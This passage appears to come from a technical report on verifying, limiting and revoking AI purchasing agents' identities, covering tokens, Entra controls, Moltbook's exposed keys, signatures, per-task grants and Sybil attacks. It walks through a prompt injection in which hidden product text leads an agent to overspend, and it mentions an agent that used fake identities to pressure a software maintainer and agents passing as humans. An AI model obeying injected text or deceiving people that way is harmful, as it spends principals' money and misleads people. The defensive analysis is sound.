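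Suppose the purchasing agent receives a token that is valid for 60 minutes, and the supplier revokes its registration at minute 10. If the supplier's servers check tokens locally, they look only at the signature and the expiry time, both of which are still in order. They will therefore accept the token for another 50 minutes. At 30 requests a minute, the agent can make 1,500 more requests:

requests after revocation = (token lifetime − token's age at revocation) × request rate

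If the token lists the agent's permissions, the same delay applies when the supplier lowers the agent's status, because the old permissions remain in the token until it expires.

A live check avoids the delay by looking up the agent's status in a central record on every request. WorkOS supports both methods for access tokens but requires a live check for API keys, which can remain valid much longer. The table compares the options for 10,000 agents that each make 30 requests a minute, including one order.

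| Method | Most requests one agent can make after revocation | Calls to the central server each second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, local check | 1,800 | About 3, for new tokens |
| 5-minute token, local check | 150 | About 33, for new tokens |
| 60-minute token, live check on orders only | 1,740, none of them orders | About 170 |
| 60-minute token, live check on every request | 0 | About 5,000 |

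A live check delays each request only slightly. If it takes 20 milliseconds, an agent making 30 requests a minute waits an extra 0.6 seconds a minute. The larger problems are needing the capacity to answer 5,000 calls a second and depending on one server. If that server fails, the supplier has to refuse every agent or admit agents it may already have revoked. It could compromise by letting agents read the catalogue during a failure but not place orders.

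Checking the agent's status only when it places an order looks like the best choice for the supplier. To enforce a daily spending limit, the supplier's software already has to look up how much the agent has spent that day, since a token issued an hour ago can't contain that figure. If the supplier keeps the agent's status in the same record, it can check both at once with almost no extra work. If an outside registrar keeps the status, the software would need to make a separate call.

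The spending limit also reduces the harm from a late revocation. Even if all 1,500 requests were orders for €5 of ink, an agent with partial status could spend only €50, or €100 if the 50 minutes ran past midnight, when the daily total resets. A rogue agent with complete status could spend €2,000 or €4,000 under the same conditions. No similar limit protects the customer data that an agent could read in 1,500 requests, so the supplier should check those requests live as well.

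SAGA, the system in which users sign their agents' keys, gives each token an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. An agent that reaches either limit has to get a new token. With a maximum of 100 requests, the revoked purchasing agent could make at most 100 more instead of 1,500. But at its normal rate, the agent would have to renew its token about every three minutes. Syros and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how long a compromised agent can do harm and the extra work of issuing tokens.

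None of these methods helps until someone notices the problem. If an intruder takes over the agent at 9:00 and the supplier finds out at 13:00, the agent will have made 7,200 requests at its normal rate. A live check can then prevent the next 1,500, but the limits already in force determine how much harm the first 7,200 could do.

### Suspension, reduced scope, revocation and reinstatement

When the supplier finds a problem, it often doesn't know the cause. The purchasing agent might have ordered 400 cartridges because the manager made a typing error, the model misread a web page, or someone stole the agent's key. Suspending the agent gives the supplier time to find out.

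Okta, which sells identity management software, lets administrators limit what an agent may do without deleting its record. A newly registered agent can be "staged", and an administrator has to add owners before activating it. Only an active agent can receive new connections to other systems. Deactivating an agent leaves its owners, credentials and linked applications in the record, so an administrator can later reactivate it without setting it up again. Administrators can delete only agents they have already deactivated, which should prevent some hasty deletions. Microsoft introduced a similar feature for ordinary applications in Entra, its identity management system. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026), a deactivated application can't get new access tokens but keeps its configuration and permissions.

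When an administrator deletes an agent's record in Okta, the agent remains in the system where it was built. It could keep running there and use any password that Okta doesn't manage.

If the cause is a mistake that the office can fix, the supplier might reduce the agent's limits instead of stopping it. It could cap orders at €50 a day for a week while the office corrects the agent's instructions. The supplier should record this as a separate restriction, *r*, and leave the status alone, because the owner's identity is still just as well verified:

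spending limit = min(*p*, *d*, *c*(*s*), *r*)

For the agent with complete status, the limit becomes min(1,000, 500, 2,000, 50) = €50. When the week ends, the supplier removes *r* and the limit returns to €500, with no new checks on the owner. The status should fall only when one of the facts it is based on is no longer true, for example if the office goes out of business.

Revocation suits registrations that the supplier never wants to accept again, such as one based on forged company papers. A stolen key doesn't require revocation, since the agent can return with a new key. Okta lets an administrator deactivate a key only if the agent has at least two, so the office would need to add a replacement before disabling the stolen one. The office could deactivate the whole agent in the meantime.

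Reinstating an agent can also make a stolen token usable again. Suppose a thief copies a 60-minute token at minute 5, the supplier suspends the agent at minute 10, and the agent returns with a new key at minute 30. If the live check only confirms that the agent is active, and the token doesn't require proof of a key, the thief's copy will work for the remaining 30 minutes. The supplier can prevent this by rejecting every token issued before the reinstatement.

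It seems sensible to let more people suspend an agent than reinstate it, because a mistaken reinstatement could cost the supplier €2,000, while a mistaken suspension might leave the office without ink for a day. But a competitor could abuse the power to suspend, so Syros and colleagues let users deactivate only their own agents. The supplier would still need the power to block an agent from its own shop, and the office would need a way to object.

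### Agents created by other agents

An agent may start a second agent to do part of its work. If the new agent could register separately and receive its own ceiling, an agent that had reached its limit could create a helper and carry on. To prevent this, an agent created by another agent should get no more than its creator has. In the formula, the creator takes the principal's place:

helper's allowed actions = creator's allowed actions ∩ what the creator delegated ∩ *C*(helper's status)

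If the purchasing agent has a limit of €50 and delegates €20 to a helper that looks for cheap paper, the helper can spend up to €20, even if it has a complete registration of its own.

The supplier has to deduct helpers' spending from their creator's €50 limit. If each helper had its own €50 limit instead, ten helpers could spend €500 together. With a shared limit, if the purchasing agent has already spent €35, the helper it created can spend only €15, even though the helper's own limit is €20. The same reasoning might justify a shared limit for all the agents that one owner registers separately.

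The rule should also cover time. A helper's permissions should end no later than its creator's, and suspending the creator should suspend its helpers. Otherwise, ten helpers could keep placing orders after the supplier had suspended the purchasing agent that created them.

The supplier can apply these rules only if it knows who created the helper. It has this information if the purchasing agent asks the supplier for the helper's token. But a helper that registers anonymously looks like any other newcomer, so the supplier would give it temporary status. Read access to the catalogue is fairly harmless, so the main danger is at higher levels of access, where a helper might find someone else to claim it.

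### Microsoft Entra's controls

Entra is a large system that handles many of these problems inside organisations. Each organisation manages the accounts of its staff and software in its own section, called a tenant. Microsoft gives agents a separate type of identity there, so administrators can set rules that apply only to agents.

Some limits apply to agents regardless of who vouches for them. Microsoft blocks agents from receiving certain high-risk permissions in Graph, the interface through which software reaches a tenant's data and settings. One blocked permission gives full control of all user accounts, and another covers the roles that determine who can administer the tenant. Even a human administrator who has these powers can't grant those permissions to an agent. Microsoft says it blocks them because agents are autonomous and could pose risks.

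Every agent identity also needs a sponsor, a person who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Microsoft says the sponsor doesn't need technical control, which belongs to the agent's owner. When an agent's access has an end date, the sponsor must either request an extension, which needs fresh approval, or let the access expire. If the sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra makes the sponsor's manager responsible, although the manager may know little about the agent.

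Administrators can stop one agent, every agent made from the same template, or all agents in the tenant. Entra also detects suspicious activity, such as a sudden increase in sign-ins, but only after the event, which is why Microsoft calls these detections "offline". An administrator who confirms that an attacker has compromised an agent sets its risk level to high. If the organisation's policy blocks high-risk agents, Entra then refuses the agent's next request for a token, but a token that the agent already has may keep working until it expires.

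The administrator can dismiss the risk and re-enable the agent if the alarm was false. If an attack did occur, Microsoft advises either replacing the agent's credentials before re-enabling it or retiring the agent. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes disabling as a temporary measure for investigations.

Microsoft warns that disabling all agents could lead teams to run them under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents. Similarly, if the ink supplier's ceiling for registered agents is too low to be useful, the office manager might let her agent log in with her own password instead.

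Entra's rule for templates differs from the rule for helpers. An administrator creates agent identities from a template called a "blueprint", which holds the credentials for all of them. Each new agent automatically receives a basic set of permissions from its blueprint through Microsoft's inheritable permissions. The administrator can list up to 40 permissions for each connected application, or let agents inherit every inheritable permission, including ones the blueprint receives later. The second option is convenient, but one careless grant to the blueprint could then widen the access of hundreds of agents.

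Inheritance doesn't set an upper limit either. Carius points out in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint* that agents can also receive permissions of their own. Unlike the rule for helpers, which limits their permissions, a blueprint therefore guarantees its agents a minimum set.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that any user in a tenant would be able to create blueprints by default from 4 November. Previously, this required an administrative or specialist role. The rollout was due to finish by late November. Administrators could turn the new default off, but Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026) warns that doing so would not remove blueprints that users had already created. The setting is also separate from the one for ordinary applications, so an organisation that had stopped its staff from registering applications would still have to turn this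 one off.

Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomed the control but objected to Microsoft turning it on by default. Carius would have preferred Microsoft to copy each organisation's existing choice about applications. He also saw a user create an agent in at least one tenant on 28 October, a week before the announced date.

A second reported change affects what existing blueprints can do. In September, Microsoft's documentation stated that every blueprint added to a tenant automatically received permission to create up to 250 agent identities. Administrators could not revoke that permission and had to disable or remove the blueprint's presence in the tenant instead. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, writes that Microsoft would stop granting the permission automatically, with enforcement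 beginning on 4 November. Administrators would have to grant it explicitly, and software that relied on the automatic grant might fail. Nair attributes the news only to "some reports", so it is less certain than the change to blueprint creation.

If Nair is right, letting every employee create a blueprint is less risky than it first appears, because the blueprint can't produce any agents until an administrator agrees. Without that requirement, one employee could apparently create a blueprint and up to 250 agents before any administrator had looked at it.

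## Stolen, forged and misused identities

These limits protect the supplier only if the supplier applies the correct status to each agent and the agent does what its principal wants. An identity can fail in four ways, and each gets past a different check.

| Failure | Example | What it gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A thief copies the purchasing agent's key and orders ink for himself | Authentication, because the key is genuine but the wrong party holds it |
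| False claim of ownership | A fraudster registers his own agent in the office manager's name | The check on who is behind the agent |
| Impersonation | An agent poses as a human customer or as a better-known agent | The check on what kind of client is asking, so the supplier applies the wrong rules |
| Misdirection | Hidden text on a web page leads the purchasing agent to buy something the manager doesn't want | Authorization, because the agent is allowed to place such orders. Every identity check gives the correct answer |

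### Stolen keys at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors in January 2026 and within minutes found a database key in the code it sends to every browser. Publishing such a key is normal with Moltbook's database software, as long as other rules restrict what each visitor can read. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database.

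The Moltbook database contained API keys for 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 human owners. A thief with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent and benefit from its reputation score, which was above 500,000 for one exposed account. Similarly, someone who stole the purchasing agent's key would get the spending limit that the office had earned by completing its registration.

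Some private messages in the database contained keys for other companies' services. If the purchasing agent had sent its shop key in one of them, a thief could have ordered ink without breaking into the office or the supplier.

Wiz contacted Moltbook on 31 January, and Moltbook secured the table of agent keys 101 minutes later. Moltbook also reset every agent's key, according to Reworked's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"*. Wiz did not report that criminals had used the keys, but another researcher had independently found the same fault. Wiz wrote that the exposure raised questions about the integrity of the site's posts, votes and scores. Resetting a key stops a thief from using it again, but doesn't reveal which earlier actions were the thief's. If a thief had ordered ink with the purchasing agent's key, the supplier's records would show only that agent 4471 placed the order.

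### False claims of ownership

The Moltbook database also exposed each agent's claim token, which a person used to claim ownership of the agent. Someone who copied the token might have been able to pose as the agent's owner as well as the agent.

WorkOS's claim procedure, in which a user reads a code from a web page and gives it to her agent, shows how a service can hinder false claims. If a fraudster registers his own agent with the office manager's email address, the server gives the agent a link for her to open. If the page showed the code to anyone with the link, the fraudster could open it himself and give the code to his agent. The supplier would then grant his agent the permissions of a claimed agent, its tokens would identify the manager as the person who had authorised it, and he could order ink at her expense.

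For this reason the page shows the code only after the user signs in. The fraudster can't sign in as the manager, and his own account won't work either, because WorkOS returns an error when the account's email address differs from the one in the registration.

If a supplier shows the code on its own website, this protection depends on the supplier's login. If the supplier's server doesn't make the visitor log in and instead copies the manager's address from the registration into its request to WorkOS, the addresses match and the fraudster sees the code. WorkOS therefore tells services to show the code only to users who have already logged in.

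The email comparison can't protect an agent that registered anonymously, because there is no address to compare. A thief with the agent's claim token could start a claim, sign in to his own account, read the code and submit it. The immediate harm would probably be small, since an unclaimed agent has few permissions.

Signing in also doesn't protect a manager who doesn't understand what she is approving. The fraudster could email her the link with a story about a delayed parcel and ask her to reply with the code. In another version, WorkOS has the agent give the user a code, which she confirms on the service's website after signing in. She then has no code to send to a fraudster, but he could still persuade her to confirm the code from his own agent. In both versions, the page should show which agent she is approving and what it will be able to do.

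### Agents that pass as other agents

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the visitor's software. Anyone can copy that text, and cloud companies rent the same IP addresses to many customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. An IETF working group has adopted the proposal, but the 1 September version is still a draft.

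Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a commercial service at agents.example.

1. The company behind the service creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent contacts the supplier, its software signs part of the request. The signature has to cover at least the supplier's domain name, the address for finding the public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
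3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address.
4. The supplier's server downloads the public key from that address, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the supplier applies its rules for agents.example, such as a limit on requests per minute.

An impostor can write "agents.example" in a request but can't produce a signature that matches a key published there. He could still get through if a careless supplier's server keeps every key it has downloaded in one list and searches the list only by the key's identifier. He first sends a request with his own web address, so the server downloads his key. He then sends another, signed with the same key but giving the agents.example address. The server finds his key in the list, accepts the signature and attributes the request to agents.example. The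 company at that address can't detect this, because the supplier's server never contacts it. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and the key together.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. If agents.example signs for all its customers with one key, the signature also does not distinguish the design office from a fraudster with an account there. The supplier still needs other evidence, such as a claimed registration, to know whom to bill.

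The minimum signature also leaves out most of the request. It covers the supplier's domain name but not the page or the contents of an order, and the draft recommends that it expire within 24 hours. Someone who saw the agent's signed request to read the catalogue, perhaps on the office's proxy server, could attach the same signature to an order for 400 cartridges. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a hash of the order. The supplier should refuse any order whose signature omits them.

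### Agents that pass as people

Few agents reliably identify themselves to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six looked like human visitors because they used strings resembling the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 agents, the index found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. It didn't test the agents, and more may sign their requests now.

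Perplexity has defended this, arguing that its assistants work like human assistants when they fetch pages for users, so they need not follow websites' instructions to crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has a point, since the office manager could send a human assistant to the shop without announcing it. But if an agent doesn't identify itself, the supplier would apply rules meant for people to software that works much faster.

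Signatures can't expose an agent posing as a person, because it won't sign its requests. A supplier can't treat every unsigned request as suspect, since people's browsers don't sign requests, but it can look for signs of automation in the visitor's behaviour.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested this by having seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in forums on a test website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students. For example, some pasted text where a person would type, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one.

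Agents can also leave traces in their requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, broke the rules that real browsers follow when they describe what a request is for. Developers can fix these inconsistencies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may behave more like people. Detection will also sometimes be wrong. A customer using accessibility software may fill in forms unusually, and the supplier would lose her business if it blocked her as an undeclared agent.

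Agents may also pose as people in settings other than shops. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent under test that used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

Simple scripts also pose as AI agents. Wiz found that people could post on Moltbook as "agents" with an ordinary web request. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, point out that a script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't prove that a language model is involved. They propose sending the visitor a long passage of invented facts with a question about it that should be easy for a model and hard for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the units in which models process text). The test is meant to make it expensive to flood a service with junk, though a script could still pay a model to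 answer. The ink supplier has less reason to care, because an order from a script is as good as any other if a verified owner pays for it.

### Genuine agents that follow an outsider's instructions

An agent can also cause harm with its own valid credential. Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent to buy five black cartridges for about €60. The supplier also lists products from outside sellers, and one seller has written in a product description, in white letters on a white background, that purchasing agents must add 12 of its €40 photo cartridges to complete an order. The agent reads this and orders the photo cartridges for €480.

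In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read. It works because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and may follow either. Developers can filter out injected instructions or train models to ignore them, but nobody has found a defence that works every time.

The manager didn't authorise the order, but none of the supplier's checks would stop it. The agent signed it with its own key, and the agent's registration is complete and truthful. The order is within the €500 that the manager delegated, is going to the office's usual address and is just small enough not to need her approval.

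Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. One user chose the computer's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

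The outside seller is in a similar position to Hardy's user. He has no right to spend the office's money, but he can influence an agent that has that right. The agent is harder to protect than the compiler because it reads instructions in ordinary language from any page it visits, while the compiler took only a file name from its user.

Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, a commercial product. In one, the agent could carry out commands from a malicious web page. Others let attackers use web addresses to extract data from services connected to the agent. The Moltbook fault could have had similar effects because it let Wiz edit existing posts. An attacker could have inserted instructions for thousands of agents to read, without needing to steal any of their keys.

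### Technical defences and their limits

A supplier and an agent's owner can make credentials harder to steal and limit what a thief can do with them. One way is to keep the agent's private key in hardware that never releases it, such as the security chip that Drake's draft requires for its top tier. A thief can't copy this key to his own computer, but while he controls the office's computer, he can have the chip sign orders.

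A service can also demand proof of possession, which means the agent must sign with its private key instead of just presenting a secret. The service then needs to store only the public key, which a thief cannot use to sign as the agent. If Moltbook had worked this way, reading its database would not have given anyone an agent's credential. But outsiders could also change the database, so an attacker might still have replaced an agent's public key with their own.

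Signing every request takes computing time, so a website may check one signature and then issue a session token for later requests. That brings back the risk of a stolen token. Meunier and Major advise that such a token should last no longer than the original signature and allow no more than the signature covered.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works. If a thief copies a large set of 60-minute tokens once, and the service issued them at evenly spread times, they will work for another 30 minutes on average. But Moltbook's table of keys remained open for 101 minutes after Wiz first contacted the company. A thief with access throughout that time could have copied new tokens as the old ones expired. A short lifetime also helps little if the thief steals the refresh token that the agent uses to get new access tokens.

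Attestation of the running software can reveal that someone has replaced or altered the agent's program. An owner could also store the key so that the hardware uses it only for an approved version of the program. A thief's own software then could not sign with the key, even on the office's computer. The measurement that identifies the program would have to include the system prompt to detect changes to the agent's standing instructions, and it would be out of date after any legitimate change by the office.

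None of these measures would have stopped the order for photo cartridges. The key was still in its chip, the agent signed the order itself, and the token was only minutes old. The program was also the approved one, and it had read a product description as part of its normal work.

Storing keys in secure hardware doesn't prevent false claims. A fraudster can protect his own agent's key this way, and if he tricks the manager into accepting the agent, every later signature will be valid.

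### Authority for each task

Hardy's remedy was to use "capabilities", each of which identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The user could not give it one for the billing records, because he would not have one himself.

The same idea suggests that an agent should get its authority task by task. When the manager asks for ink, her software could sign a grant that allows one order of up to five black cartridges, for no more than €60, delivered to the office before 18:00. The supplier would then apply the grant's amount, *g*, along with the limits on the principal (*p*), the delegation (*d*) and the agent's status (*c*(*s*)):

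spending limit = min(*p*, *d*, *c*(*s*), *g*)

The limit for this task is min(1,000, 500, 2,000, 60) = €60, so the supplier rejects the €480 order. The grant would also reduce losses from theft. With a standing limit of €500 a day, a thief who controlled the agent unnoticed for 30 days could spend €15,000. If the agent instead received 40 grants of €60 in that time, the thief could spend at most €2,400, and only on the items in each grant.

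The manager's software has to set the terms of the agent's grant before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. If the agent read the catalogue before drafting its own grant, the draft might include the 12 photo cartridges. The manager might notice, but she might also approve the draft without reading it.

Grants are also harder to write for open-ended work. "Buy five black cartridges" has clear limits, but "keep the office stocked" could cover almost anything in the catalogue, and a grant broad enough for it would be close to standing authority. Specifying every item and price would take the manager about as much work as placing the order herself. Even a narrow grant leaves some room for misdirection, since hidden text could lead the agent to buy a €60 set of cartridges when an equally good set costs €35.

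These problems limit how far grants can replace standing authority. Grants also can't replace registration, because a grant is of little use to a supplier that doesn't know who signed it. An anonymous agent could present a specific grant for €60, signed with a key the supplier has never seen, and the supplier would have nobody to bill. The supplier can use the agent's status to check whether an answerable owner is behind the grant. The ceiling also still applies if the manager signs a grant for far too much.

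If the office disputes an order, the supplier needs both the grant, to show what the office approved, and the registration, to identify whom to pursue. This is better than standing authority, which lets the supplier prove that the office's agent ordered 12 photo cartridges but not that the office wanted them.

The supplier should therefore use registration status to decide which owners' grants to accept and how large those grants can be. It should then use the grants to decide what each agent may buy. Agents that only read the public catalogue don't need grants.

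## One controller with many registered agents

The supplier's ceiling of €50 a day applies to each agent with partial status, not to the person who controls it. A fraudster can open 200 email accounts and use each one to claim an agent. Each agent stays within its limit, but together they can order ink worth 200 × €50 = €10,000 a day. That is five times what the supplier allows one fully registered agent, and the supplier has no verified owner to pursue. If the agents order this much every day for 30 days and the fraudster never pays, the supplier loses €300,000.

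The other limits multiply in the same way. At 30 requests a minute each, the 200 agents can make 6,000 requests a minute, compared with 120 for one agent with complete status. But having many agents doesn't prove fraud. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, the average owner had about 88.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and the identities that one controller secretly runs are Sybil identities. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about networks of computers that belong to strangers. A user of such a network might store copies of a file on five machines in case one is hostile. The copies give no protection if one stranger controls all five.

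Douceur asked how a participant could tell that two identities belong to two different parties. Without a central authority, the participant can rely only on its own tests and on what others tell it.

A test has to demand something that one party couldn't do for two identities at once. Suppose the supplier gives each new agent a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute to solve. A fraudster with 50 times the computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute. If the supplier accepts registrations at any hour, it can't test every agent at once, and the fraudster doesn't need the extra power because one ordinary computer can solve 1,440 puzzles in a day.

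Relying on others to vouch for an agent fails for a different reason. Suppose the supplier accepts any agent that three existing customers vouch for. Once the fraudster has three accepted agents, they can vouch for as many more as he likes.

Douceur concluded that only a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. A service's operator may depend on such an authority without realizing it. A service that counts IP addresses or hardware keys relies on whoever issues them, and it can lose its protection if the issuer changes how it issues them.

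An authority still needs a way to make sure that nobody gets two certificates. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur offers no method for this, and in practice someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The supplier's problem is slightly easier than Douceur's because the supplier doesn't need to know how many people are behind its 200 agents if it can make the extra agents unprofitable or useless.

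### When mass registration pays

Creating one more agent pays if the expected gain before the supplier blocks it exceeds the cost of creating it:

gain per day × expected days before the block > cost of one identity

Suppose the fraudster resells each day's €50 of ink for €25, and the supplier takes an average of four days to block an agent. Each agent then brings in €100 on average. If the email address and few minutes of work for each agent cost him €1, he makes €99 per agent and €19,800 from all 200.

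The condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, so if one fraudulent agent is profitable, a thousand are too. In practice there is some limit, because a thousand similar agents are easier to notice than one, and the fraudster has to find buyers for the ink.

Blocking agents faster would not be enough, because the fraudster would gain €25 for each €1 he spent even if the supplier blocked every agent after one day. The supplier could remove this gain by demanding payment before shipping, but there would still be other reasons to have many agents. For example, an outside seller on the supplier's site might use 200 fake customers to praise his photo cartridges. He could let them pay for their orders, since most of the money would come back to him.

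### ERC-8004, a registry open to anyone

Fake praise already appears to be common in ERC-8004, the largest open system for registering agents. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain without a central operator. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

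The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The owner can attach a link to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. A rating contains a score, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other address can.
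- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker might repeat the task and forfeit money if its verdict is wrong.

Registering takes a blockchain address and a small transaction fee. The entry is permanent, but it proves only that somebody controls the address. The ink supplier would have no more reason to trust an agent with such an entry than one with a temporary registration, unless the agent's ratings were reliable.

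For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the transaction fees, related payments and the files that the entries linked to. They left out the validation registry because they found no working deployment of it on these chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
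| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

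The cost of moving a score is so low because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone adds top ratings of 100 to bring the average up to 90. The number needed is

*k* = *n* × (90 − *m*) / (100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one. The formula makes scores look harder to manipulate than they are, because it assumes that ratings fall between 0 and 100, while the registry accepts almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

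On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of shifting a score. The attack is cheap by that comparison, but an agent's past income isn't the amount an attacker would gain.

ERC-8004 warns about Sybil identities and doesn't present the plain average rating as a measure of trust. It expects each user, or an outside rating service, to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that those services would have to work from the same ratings, nearly all of which lack evidence. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

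### How reliable the flagging is

To find reviewers with a common controller, Xiong and colleagues traced how each reviewer's blockchain address was first funded. A new address normally can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it funds. For each reviewer, they identified the first address to send funds, then that address's own first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers who led back to the same origin as one group, even if they were on different chains, and flagged them.

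The behaviour of some groups supports this reading. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of those ratings were 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more.

But addresses with the same funder don't always have the same controller. Two strangers can share a funder if they withdraw their first coins from the same exchange, and the rule as Xiong and colleagues describe it excludes smart contracts but not exchanges. Platforms also act for many people. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform funded its users' addresses from one account, honest reviewers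 would look like a single group.

The rule can also miss Sybil identities. It would probably not have caught the 80 addresses on Base, because a smart contract funded them, and a careful attacker can fund each address from a different source. There was no list of known controllers to check the results against, so nobody knows the error rate. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns when they explain the method, although their summary is more definite.

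The flagged ratings do not always look like promotion. Where an agent also had other ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some may come from crude automatic rating services rather than from sellers praising themselves.

The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common source of funds. The main argument against relying on the scores, and a stronger one than the percentages, is that anyone can shift a score cheaply. If the ink supplier raised an agent's ceiling from €50 to €2,000 for a score above 90, a fraudster could buy the increase for less than six cents at the median cost on any of the three chains.

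### Making each identity more expensive

The supplier can make extra agents costly, or it can stop them from giving their controller extra permissions. The table applies each remedy to the fraudster's 200 agents, using invented amounts.

| Remedy | What the fraudster needs for 200 agents | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| A fee of €100 per agent | €20,000, which he never gets back | Hobbyists and small offices that order too little to recover the fee |
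| A deposit of €1,500 per agent | €300,000, which he gets back only if every agent pays its bills | Owners who can't spare the money |
| One identity per device | 200 devices | Agents in cloud services that give them no security chip of their own |
| One verified owner with a pooled limit | One verified identity, but he gets only one limit | Owners who have no papers, need anonymity or live where the supplier can't check them |
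| Trust from existing participants | Participants who will trust his agents with their money | Newcomers whom nobody knows |

A fee deters a fraudster if it exceeds the fraudster's profit, which was €99 per agent. But if the supplier took eight days to block an agent instead of four, each agent would bring in €200 and the fraud would be profitable again. The supplier would have to set the fee high enough to deter the most successful fraudster, and the design office would have to pay it too.

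A deposit is fairer because honest owners get it back. The €1,500 in the table is the most that one agent with partial status can leave unpaid in 30 days. A deposit of that size on each agent covers its possible debt, however many agents the fraudster has. But an office that borrows the €1,500 at 8% pays €120 a year in interest.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this trade-off in an economic model of agents with reputations. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive but raises the cost of honest business, and it can change how much effort an honest agent makes. The supplier is a poor choice to decide when an owner forfeits the deposit, because it would gain from every decision against a customer.

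Drake proposes a rule of one identity per device for the two highest hardware tiers, so someone without spare devices has to buy one for each new agent. If a security key costs €30, the fraudster still makes €69 per agent. A company with 200 computers, or a criminal who has taken over 200 of other people's, already has the hardware. As with Douceur's puzzles, a party with 200 times the resources gets 200 identities. The rule does help after a block, because the fraudster can't register again with the same device.

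### Pooling limits by owner

If the supplier knows who owns each agent, it can set one limit for the owner:

total spending by all the owner's agents ≤ the owner's limit

A fully registered owner with 200 agents can then spend a total of €2,000 a day, not €400,000. One agent can spend it all, or each can spend €10. Registering another agent doesn't raise this limit, so the only reason to do so is to get more work done.

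Xiong and colleagues recommend the same principle for ERC-8004's ratings. They would cap influence per principal rather than per address, and would extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address in the owner's funding group. They suggest grouping addresses by verified identity or shared funding.

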